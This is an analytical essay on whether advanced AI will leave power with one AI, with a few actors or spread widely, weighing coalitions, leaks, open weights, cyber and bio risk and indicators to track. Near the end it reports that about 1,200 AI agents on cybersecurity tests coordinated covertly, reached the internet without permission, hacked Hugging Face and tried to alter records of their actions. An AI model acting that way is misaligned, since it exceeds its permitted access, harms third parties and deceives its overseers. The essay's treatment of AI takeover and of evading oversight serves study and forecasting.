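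A clumsy coalition would barely hold off a leader with a three-month doubling time, about the pace METR's estimate implies. But the example treats AI capability as the only source of strength, and the rivals would also have chips, money and perhaps government support. AI is also not yet capable enough for a 2.5-fold lead to let anyone conquer anything.

Millidge bases his case for coalitions on strategy games such as *Civilization*. Larger empires in these games grow faster, so a player who gets ahead of the computer's empires usually wins. But human opponents can see what will happen if they do nothing, so they ally against the strongest player, and the game often settles into two balanced alliances. AIs that cared about their own survival would have the same reason to cooperate, as would the people directing them.

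He concedes that coalitions are easier in games, because players can communicate instantly and care only about winning. History suggests coalitions can also be slow. The European powers formed seven between 1792 and 1815 before finally defeating France. Rivals of a leading AI company might have a few months to unite, and some would be American and others Chinese. They would also have to notice the danger, which would be hard if the leader kept its best model secret. The leader could offer one of them a share of the gains, much as the AIs do in "AI 2027".

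A leader might also win gradually, by growing slightly faster than everyone else until it outgrew them all. Human empires and companies tend to stop growing when they become too large to manage, because their members misunderstand one another or pursue their own interests. Copies of one AI could share information far faster than people can talk, and might all have the same goals. Millidge still expects a coalition to restrain such a leader unless growth is extremely fast.

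He thinks the most likely alternative to a singleton is an oligopoly of powerful AIs, so even if the argument for a singleton fails, power would not necessarily be distributed.

### Shared ideas, leaks and governments

The economist Robin Hanson has objected to the third step since a debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that technological progress usually comes from many small improvements by different people, and that no single insight makes one team unbeatable. Companies buy one another's products, hire one another's staff and copy what works. An AI company that tried to invent everything itself would fall behind those that learned from everyone else. On this view, AI could speed up the whole industry, as machines did in the industrial revolution, without any one firm leaving the rest behind.

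The record so far mostly supports Hanson. Several companies have led the field in turn, and open-weight developers have stayed within months of them. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's advantage from reasoning models lasted about a year before Anthropic had a similar speed-up and then overtook OpenAI. Yudkowsky could reply that humans did most of the research during this period. Once a company's own AI does the research, fewer people would take ideas to competitors, and the company would have less need to buy outside help.

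Companies are also becoming more careful about what they share. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI published its loss data even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but withheld the methods behind the improvement.

A lead in algorithms is easier to lose than a lead in chips, because employees can take their knowledge of training methods with them when they leave. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have driven most recent progress, much of today's lead consists of knowledge that could leak. A thief who copied a model's weights would get the results of that knowledge immediately, but would still need enough chips to run many copies of the model.

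Rapid progress would make each leak less useful. In the accelerating example above, a rival that stole everything the leader had in month 6 would match it that day, but by month 7 the leader would be eight times as capable as the stolen version. The rival could use the stolen software to accelerate its own research only if it had comparable hardware ready, so a leak would help a well-equipped competitor far more than it would help the public.

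Governments could step in before a lead became decisive. A frontier laboratory needs large data centres, electricity, chips and legal permission to operate, and a state can cut off all of them. An AI that had already copied itself to other countries, or that a government depended on for defence, would be much harder to stop than Anthropic's models were in June 2026.

Officials would first have to know that they needed to act. METR could not publish its strongest evidence about Anthropic, so the public report is incomplete. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena the company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that pretraining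 loss does not reflect any of a model's gains from reinforcement learning. A developer could obey such a limit and keep improving its models in other ways.

A state with a large lead might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons to avoid another war. An AI acting on its own might not share those reasons.

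Government intervention could even help a single system to win. In the earlier example of a leader and five rivals, with a doubling time of four months, the leader has a strength of 2 against the coalition's 5, so the coalition can contain it. If a government that feared foreign competition merged the leader with two of those rivals, the combined project would have a strength of 4 against the remaining rivals' 3.

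## Does spreading powerful AI create pressure for central control?

Giving everyone powerful AI could lead to central control if it let a few users cause disasters that nobody could prevent. Governments might respond by watching everyone closely or taking AI away from most people, which would make whoever ran these controls very powerful. Attacks on software in 2026 did not cause damage on that scale, but AI companies already restrict access to models that could help with such attacks.

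### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom's 2019 paper on technology in general, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

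The main example in Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. No government could have kept the method secret for long or got rid of all the glass and metal. He thinks that once a few cities were in ruins, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

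The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

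- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing something highly illegal.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

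The number of people with access matters because even very rare motives turn up in a large enough group. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. Suppose a billion people have an AI that could help them do it. One in a million of them is 1,000 people, and if each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year, there would be about ten disasters a year. To cut that to one a century, the government would have to either watch all billion users closely enough to stop 999 out of every 1,000 attacks that would otherwise succeed, or take the AI away from 999 million of them.

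The danger also depends on how much harm one attack can do. If five people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release.

Bostrom describes a possible system of effective surveillance in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion. A world government strong enough to make every country adopt it could also become a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology that captured it might never lose power.

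Less drastic measures would work against some threats. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to buy a DNA synthesis machine. This is like offering a model through an API instead of releasing its weights. Customers still get what they need, but the provider can see each order and refuse it.

Watching individuals would not help if the danger came from states. For example, a new weapon might give whichever country attacked first such a huge advantage that each felt it had to strike before the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few governments would not solve that problem. Bostrom thinks solving it would take effective global governance.

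*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Nielsen defines "recipes for ruin" as simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to find some eventually and thinks superintelligence would greatly speed up the search. Making AI obedient would not remove this danger, because it would also obey a doomsday cult.

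### What the 2026 software figures show

Computer security is a good place to test these ideas because organisations keep public records of software flaws and AI has become very good at finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

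Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 new security flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. According to the French technology site Clubic, the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before.

Because the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has grown as fast as the total. For example, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a similar finding from Google, that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%.

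The share of registered flaws that attackers exploit is also a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws and attacks, deliberately does not calculate it. More organisations can now register flaws, so the total would have grown even if nobody had found flaws any faster. The extra registrations could therefore hide a rise in the share that attackers exploit.

*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher who says AI has so far helped people find security flaws more than exploit them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits 442 recorded flaws to Anthropic, only two of which attackers had exploited by November. However, defenders found and reported these flaws. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret,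 so it enters the records only if somebody notices the attack or finds the same flaw.

Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The company reports them to the people who maintain the code, who are often volunteers.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
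|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

The number of fixes is disputed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the higher count of 629 also includes fixes by maintainers who may never have replied to Anthropic. Depending on the count, maintainers have fixed 4% or 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. Cornelißen adds that outsiders cannot count the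 flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

Even at the higher figure of 629 fixes in about seven months, maintainers would need another four years to deal with the reports they already have. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, and at that pace clearing the backlog would take about half a century. Over the same eight weeks, Claude flagged nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

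Many reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. They rejected 19, rated six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked for Anthropic, but had checked only a sixth of the total.

Attackers can move much faster. On 8 November, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software for keeping medical records. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attacks on decoy systems began within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. These counts don't show whether the attackers used AI, but a few attackers can threaten every clinic that is slow to update.

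Early access to a better model gives defenders a head start only if they can use it in time. An open-weight model close to Mythos Preview arrived four to five months after Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos Preview. If a partner found a flaw on the first day and all its customers had installed a fix three months later, attackers with the open model would be too late. If the fix took a year to reach every customer, attackers would have seven or eight months to use the flaw.

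AI has made attacks more common but has not made software impossible to defend. Each fix works against every attacker, and AI could help write fixes as well as find flaws. Nothing in 2026 came near Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best hacking models, so the pressure to control access began well before any catastrophe.

### Why biology may be different

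Software maintainers can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but vaccinating people against a new virus takes much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first large vaccination campaigns began that December. By then the virus had spread around the world. A contagious disease also spreads by itself, so one successful attacker could do far more harm than a hacker who breaks into one clinic.

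Nielsen notes that many people see engineered diseases as the most imminent danger of this kind. He cites researchers who accidentally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, much deadlier. Later versions killed even vaccinated mice, and some scientists fear that a similar change could make human smallpox as deadly. But trained scientists did this work in laboratories, so it doesn't show that AI could guide a beginner through making a human disease.

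People planning a biological attack also face obstacles that hackers do not. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and they can lose weeks to each failed attempt, while a hacker can run the same program a thousand times in an afternoon. These obstacles give governments things to control besides AI, so they could check DNA orders and monitor some laboratories without restricting most people's chatbots.

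This would stop working if the equipment became as common as glass and batteries. Governments would then have to stop people from getting the instructions, which would mean controlling AI itself. Biology has no equivalent of the public counts of software flaws, so forecasts of when this might happen depend mostly on expert judgement.

### How much freedom to give up

In the August interview where he predicted a boom in small businesses, Altman also said that AI could one day escape human control, but that fear of this could lead to control by a few. Wheatley quotes him describing people who think "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley thinks he meant Amodei, who warned in June that Mythos posed "very real risks" to computer security. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI systems.

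In practice the two men are closer than this suggests. Altman had already written that OpenAI might have to give up some empowerment for resilience, and both companies reserve their strongest hacking tools for people they trust. The two men disagree more about how much power governments should have. If governments can block a model, companies no longer have the final say on whether their products are safe. But officials can make mistakes, and when the US government shut down Fable 5, it did not explain its security concern in detail.

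Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in a July essay for Windows on Theory that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including well-meaning AI systems. He points out that governments have often cited threats, including real ones, to justify taking away people's freedoms. There were many Soviet spies during the McCarthy era, and the NSA was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. Barak thinks that, in hindsight, neither threat justified the loss of liberty.

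These examples are a good reason to distrust officials who ask for more power. They are less useful for judging a black ball, because no spy or terrorist of those years could have killed a billion people. Barak wants to base decisions about safeguards on evidence of how large the risks are and how well the safeguards work. That approach suits hacking, where most failures are small and people can learn from them, but with an engineered pandemic the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself.

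Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for developing defensive technology faster than offensive technology, an approach he calls "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. Better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software would all make it harder for one person to cause a disaster, and they would work without anyone having to watch everyone. Nielsen's essay partly supports this approach. He points out that the danger of a technology depends on what people have already built, so missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield comes first. But he thinks some recipes for ruin could be almost impossible to defend against.

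*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the forum LessWrong, goes much further towards central control. Its author thinks today's open-weight models probably make the world safer. But once AI can invent weapons and build better AI, he expects some users to attack, and he doubts that defenders can prepare for every new weapon. Preventing attacks would then require surveillance of everyone, so whoever ran it would hold the power that sharing AI was meant to spread.

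He concludes that control by one person or a small group may be the least bad option. He argues that dictators have usually hurt people out of fear, greed or ignorance, and that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, plenty of everything and honest advice. He expects such a ruler to become kinder over time, and puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%, though he admits that his estimates are very uncertain. He would rather the world slowed down or stopped building such AI.

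One commenter called this wishful thinking and joked that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter mainly objected that decent people don't hurt others even when they could gain from it, so removing the temptation would not make a cruel ruler decent. Another problem is that although most people may well be kind when they feel safe, the winner of a struggle for absolute power would not be a typical person. If the ruler turned out to be bad, nobody could remove them.

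### The dispute over open weights

This disagreement matters in practice for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take one back after publishing it. Wheatley reports that Anthropic declined in July 2026 to endorse such models and has never released one. But Anthropic seems to have joined Nvidia that month in opposing blanket bans on them. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta argue that American developers should release more open models or risk losing customers to Chinese ones. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful models closed.

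On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, companies choose these models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to customise. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

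The last recommendation shows that the chairs are worried mainly about China. A criminal could download an American model just as easily and strip out its safeguards. One way to separate the arguments is to ask whether each would still apply if an American company had released the same weights.

| Argument about a Chinese open-weight model | Type | Would it apply to the same model from an American company? |
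|---|---|---|
| Criminals could remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall it | Safety | Yes |
| American companies could come to depend on Chinese developers | National | No |
| The developer could have hidden something harmful in it | Safety and national | Yes, though Americans might trust the developer more |
| It takes customers from companies that sell closed models | Commercial | Yes |

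Companies' safety arguments often match their commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if fewer people used open ones. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it gains when more people run their own. These interests don't make either company wrong, and outside researchers can independently check how easily users remove a model's safeguards.

A rule that covered only American developers would do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. GLM-5.3 is Chinese, and people all over the world have already downloaded it. Strict American rules might increase the use of Chinese models, which is the opposite of what the House chairs want. A safety rule would have to cover the leading developers in both countries and take effect before they published the weights.

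### One AI or many as an alignment problem

If one AI controlled everything, its makers would have a single chance to align it with what people intend, since nobody could correct it afterwards. With many AIs, people could use the others to stop one that went wrong, and learn from the failure. But there would be more AIs that could go wrong, and developers would have less time to make each one safe because they would be competing.

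Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. The table compares the chance of disaster with one AI and with ten equally powerful ones.

| Assumption | One AI | Ten AIs |
|---|---|---|
| A single misaligned AI can cause a disaster, and failures are independent | 5% | 40% |
| A majority must be misaligned, and failures are independent | 5% | About 3 in a million |
| All the AIs share the same flaw, or none has it | 5% | 5% |

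Having ten AIs is much worse than having one if attackers have the advantage, because one bad AI may be enough for an attack to succeed. Having many is much safer if defenders have the advantage, since nine good AIs can contain a bad one. The last row matters because developers train their models in similar ways and often copy one another, so their AIs could fail together.

Competition could also raise the 5% risk that each AI is misaligned. A developer that spends an extra six months on testing may lose its customers to one that doesn't. If rushing doubled the risk for each AI to 10%, the chance that at least one of the ten was misaligned would rise from 40% to 65%. A developer with no rivals could take its time, though it would have nobody to point out its mistakes.

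The LessWrong essay favours concentration partly for this reason, and would leave the question open if misalignment were not a concern. Dickens points out that many AIs could cause terrible harm even if each did exactly what its owner wanted. The owners would still have conflicting goals, and their superintelligent AIs could fight wars, take revenge or threaten torture on their behalf. He adds that sharing AI among all humans would not help animals, which cannot use it to defend their interests.

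There are options between a single AI and one for each person. Ball's balance of power, for example, needs only enough strong groups to restrain one another. With a few developers, governments could inspect every project and still have other systems to use if one failed. The developers could also agree to slow down, which would be almost impossible with thousands of them.

Dickens's own plan for sharing AI would need a lot of central enforcement. To stop any developer from racing ahead, he thinks countries would have to sign a binding treaty, monitor AI chips and be able to shut down a rogue developer's data centres remotely. He gives the plan perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of getting around a leader's refusal to share, and would rather pause frontier development altogether.

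Whoever held that off switch could use it against rivals. In 2025 Buterin suggested a design that would make this harder. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week, and each approval would cover every chip in the world or none. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, but they could not exempt a favoured country or company.

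## What evidence would distinguish the outcomes?

The most useful evidence would be a change that is likely if one outcome is coming and unlikely if either of the others is, such as one developer pulling a year ahead of all its rivals. Most of the evidence people cite today, including the huge number of chatbot users, is about equally likely under all three outcomes. Much of the better evidence is inside the AI labs, and some of it may appear only when little time is left to act.

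### How much an observation should change someone's mind

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If the ratio is close to 1, the observation should hardly change anyone's mind, however impressive it is.

About a billion people use AI, but this is only weak evidence that it spreads power. A company hoping to build a superintelligence that dominates everyone else would also want a billion users, because they help pay for the research. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of the year. Suppose a billion users would be 95% likely before a distributed outcome and 90% likely before a fast takeover. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.95, so someone who gave a takeover a 20% chance should lower that to 19%.

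Falling AI prices don't distinguish the outcomes either, because a software improvement that halves the cost of answering a customer also lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

The close race between laboratories shows that nobody has a decisive lead yet, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if progress sped up a lot. People often cite the race as a reason to expect many AIs of similar strength. Millidge points out in a footnote to his January essay that people who expect a single winner would also predict a race like this one. Companies that think the winner will take everything have the strongest reason to hurry.

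Stronger evidence could quickly change how likely each outcome looks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Out of 1,000 possible futures, a few people or one AI end up in control in 200, and power is distributed in the other 800. Someone then learns that the leading laboratory has stopped selling anything close to its best model. This happens in 60% of the centralised futures and 20% of the distributed ones, so it is three times as likely under centralisation. Later, a government moves most of its country's AI chips into a single project. Among the futures in which the laboratory stopped selling, this happens in 50% of the centralised ones and 5% of the distributed ones, so it is ten times as likely under centralisation.

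| What the person knows | Centralised futures left | Distributed futures left | Chance of centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The laboratory stopped selling its best models | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| The government also merged the chips | 60 | 8 | 88% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 4, or 43%, and multiplying that result by 10 gives 30 to 4, or 88%.

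The same person should lower the estimate if the laboratory keeps selling its best models. That happens in 80 of the centralised futures and 640 of the distributed ones, so the chance of centralisation becomes 11%.

Multiplying the ratios works only if the government's decision is still ten times as likely under centralisation once the person knows what the laboratory did. The two events could easily have a common cause. A government alarmed by one powerful model might both order the laboratory to stop selling it and take over the chips. The takeover might then happen in 50% of the centralised futures where the laboratory stops selling and 25% of the distributed ones, so it would be only twice as likely under centralisation. The chance of centralisation would rise to 60% instead of 88%.

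METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, Cotra's analysis of it and the AI Futures Project's new forecasts are easy to mistake for three independent pieces of evidence, but all rely heavily on evidence from one laboratory. If each were three times as likely under centralisation as under a spread of power, counting them separately would raise a 20% chance of centralisation to 87%. Counting them as one observation would raise it to 43%.

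### What to expect before each outcome

The table lists eight indicators people could track. A fast takeover by one AI is the hardest outcome to foresee, because several of the indicators might look normal until shortly before it happened.

| Indicator | Before a distributed outcome | Before control by a few | Before control by one AI | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | Stays short | Grows, or open releases stop | May stay short, then grow suddenly | 3 to 10 months, depending on the test |
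| Internal-to-public lag | Stays short | Grows | Grows as AI takes over research | About 5 index points at Anthropic |
| Leader's margin over rivals | Small, with frequent changes of leader | Small within a leading group that leaves others behind | Small, then suddenly very large | 2.7 points in May; none on hacking in October |
| Speed-up of AI research | Similar at many developers | Mostly at a few developers | Large and growing at one developer | About 2 times at Anthropic |
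| Compute shares | More owners | A few companies or states own most of it | One project or AI controls most of it | Five companies own 71% |
| Users' ability to switch | Easy | Hard, or every provider has the same limits | Easy until the takeover | Easy for many API customers; unknown for chatbot users |
| Income going to labour | Holds up, or people have other secure income | Falls | May not change in time | About 60% in the United States |
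| States' dependence on human staff | Stays high | Falls, especially in the army and police | May stay high until the takeover | No good measure |

### Measuring lags and leads

Epoch AI and government testers such as AISI publish estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. The lag can look smaller than it is if developers train on public tests or laboratories hold back their best models.

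The internal-to-public lag is harder to measure, but Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculates it for Anthropic from a chart in METR's report. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. From late February to late September 2026, the daily gap between the best internal and public models averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index, or 5.4 points after allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable.

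The time it takes to gain five points depends on the pace of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's estimates that growth was 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year after it. Five points takes about four months at the slower pace and two at the faster one. A small research team may also have used each model before most of the staff could.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to grow. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model on tasks such as making slides, which do little for AI research. This slows work on the next model. A company that thinks it is close to superintelligence might also care less about this year's sales and worry that each release would increase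 public anger about jobs.

A growing gap could also result from caution. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is growing dangerously faster than people's ability to control it. If a laboratory keeps a model from the public because its safeguards are weak, that is only modest evidence that the laboratory wants to dominate its rivals. Using the same model to build the next one would be stronger evidence. Whatever the laboratory's motive, users would have worse AI than the laboratory does.

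The index Epoch AI uses to measure the open-weight lag also shows how far the leading company is ahead. In the data up to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4 points. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 156.6. At the frontier's usual rate of progress, that gap is a little over two months. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so Google could have been level or ahead. Anthropic and Meta were also within about 4 points of OpenAI.

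Anthropic may actually have been in the lead. Those scores leave out its Mythos Preview model, which only selected organisations could use at the time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's version of the index. Adding 8 points to Opus 4.6's score in Epoch AI's data gives about 163, well above GPT-5.5 Pro. The two indexes may not match exactly, but a ranking of only public models can put the wrong company first.

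### Measuring the speed of AI research

Anthropic defined a dramatic speed-up in advance. Under its safety policy, as Cotra explains, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

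Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, but people can still disagree about whether a company has crossed it, partly because the answer can depend on where they split the data into "before" and "after". Anthropic's progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend changes at Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends heavily on Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, scored less than 1 point above Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index, so someone following only the Opus models would have seen no speed-up.

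It is also hard to work out how much of a speed-up AI caused. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) puts the share below 50%. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips also speed up progress.

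He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles a company's effective labour, progress becomes twice as fast when the company also doubles its research compute, but only 1.46 times as fast when it adds no chips. This matters for predicting a takeover because a company can copy its AI researchers much faster than it can build data centres.

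Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats the size of the boost from AI as something better measurements could settle. Its forecast for advanced AI would move much earlier if the boost turned out to be much larger than it estimates. It suggests that some people at Anthropic might expect advanced AI later if the boost were much smaller than they think. A measurement could therefore change minds on both sides, which is unusual.

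To tell where power is going, researchers would need to make the same measurements at several laboratories, because a faster pace could affect every developer equally. If Anthropic became five times as fast while its rivals became twice as fast, that would be far more worrying than if all of them became five times as fast.

### Measuring chips, switching, wages and state staff

Epoch AI estimates compute shares mainly by counting chips and working out who owns them. These shares can mislead because an owner may rent a data centre to a rival or sell most of its chips' time to the public. It would therefore also be useful to know how each company divides its chips between customers and its own research.

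OpenRouter's sales show how quickly programmers switch models, but nobody regularly measures how easily chatbot users can. Researchers could test this by asking a random sample of people and small firms to move to another provider for a month, then recording how long the move took, what work the users lost and whether the new provider refused anything the old one had allowed. They should repeat the test with models that run on different companies' chips, because ten chatbots in one company's data centres could all go offline together.

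National statistical agencies publish labour's share of income. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from automating some office jobs from start to finish, but says the data show no sign that it has done so yet. Labour's share could fall for reasons other than AI, such as cheaper imports or higher rents. It could also stay steady while most people's wages fell, if a few AI researchers earned enormous salaries. The median wage would show that fall, but not whether people had replaced lost wages with investments or benefits.

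Governments also publish how many officials, police officers and soldiers they employ. These totals omit many contractors, and a government can cut staff to save money without using AI. Since rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, a better measure would be how many people could stop an operation by refusing to take part. An army could employ 100,000 people and still launch a drone attack that none of them could prevent.

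### What would count as strong evidence

The thresholds in this table are rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably move any of them.

| Indicator | Strong evidence for centralisation | Strong evidence for a distributed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | More than two years on private tests | Less than three months behind the laboratories' internal models |
| Internal-to-public lag | More than a year, while the laboratory uses the hidden model for research | Almost none, with outside inspectors confirming it |
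| Leader's margin | More than a year and still growing | Many developers stay within months of each other as research speeds up |
| Speed-up of AI research | At least fivefold at one developer and much less elsewhere | At least fivefold at many developers |
| Compute shares | One company or government controls more than half | Many independent owners together hold most of it |
| Ability to switch | All major providers cut off the same large group of people | Most people can move within days, including to hardware their own group controls |
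| Income going to labour | Falls by 10 percentage points in a few years, with no secure replacement | Holds up after AI can do most jobs |
| Dependence on human staff | A state can use force on its own people without anyone able to refuse | Officials and soldiers can still refuse after AI could have replaced them |

The threshold for the leader's margin is based on the assumption that capability doubles every three months. A developer one year ahead would then be 16 times as capable as its nearest rival, enough to outmatch a coalition of five rivals.

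Most of these changes would not show whether people or an AI were in charge. One way to find out is to track what AI systems do against their developers' wishes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

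This is some evidence that developers could lose control of their systems, but people did discover what had happened. Agents that cheat on a test may still be unable to run a company or a country. Repeated cases in which AI kept computing power or money after its developer tried to take them back would be much stronger evidence for the single-superintelligence outcome.

### What laboratories could report

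Outsiders cannot measure most of this without help from the laboratories. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies, governments and independent researchers could use. Some of them bear directly on who holds power:

- **How a company divides its compute.** If AI is taking over research, more of the company's chips should go to running AI for its own staff and less to its customers.
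- **Compute's share of research spending.** A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff has a share of 80%. A rise to 95% could mean that AI had replaced researchers, or simply that the company had paid for a bigger training run.
- **The number of human researchers.** If it falls sharply, a handful of people could end up making decisions that thousands once had some influence over. But it could rise until just before full automation, because people become more valuable while AI still needs them for a few tasks.
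- **What AI may do without approval.** Companies could list whether AI can change important code, start a training run or release a model without a person's permission. The written rules could still differ from what happens in practice if people approve everything without reading it.

Companies consider some of this information very sensitive, especially how they use their compute. The paper therefore suggests that they report it to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but hide the change that matters most here, one company gaining a large lead over the others. Governments would need separate figures for each company even if the public saw only the total.

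In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic already publishes some data on how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

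These measures are voluntary, and the company decides what to publish. When METR studied Anthropic, it had the right to disclose whether important findings rested on redacted evidence, but not to publish that evidence. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff, give them more detailed answer options and report other evidence that might give an earlier warning.

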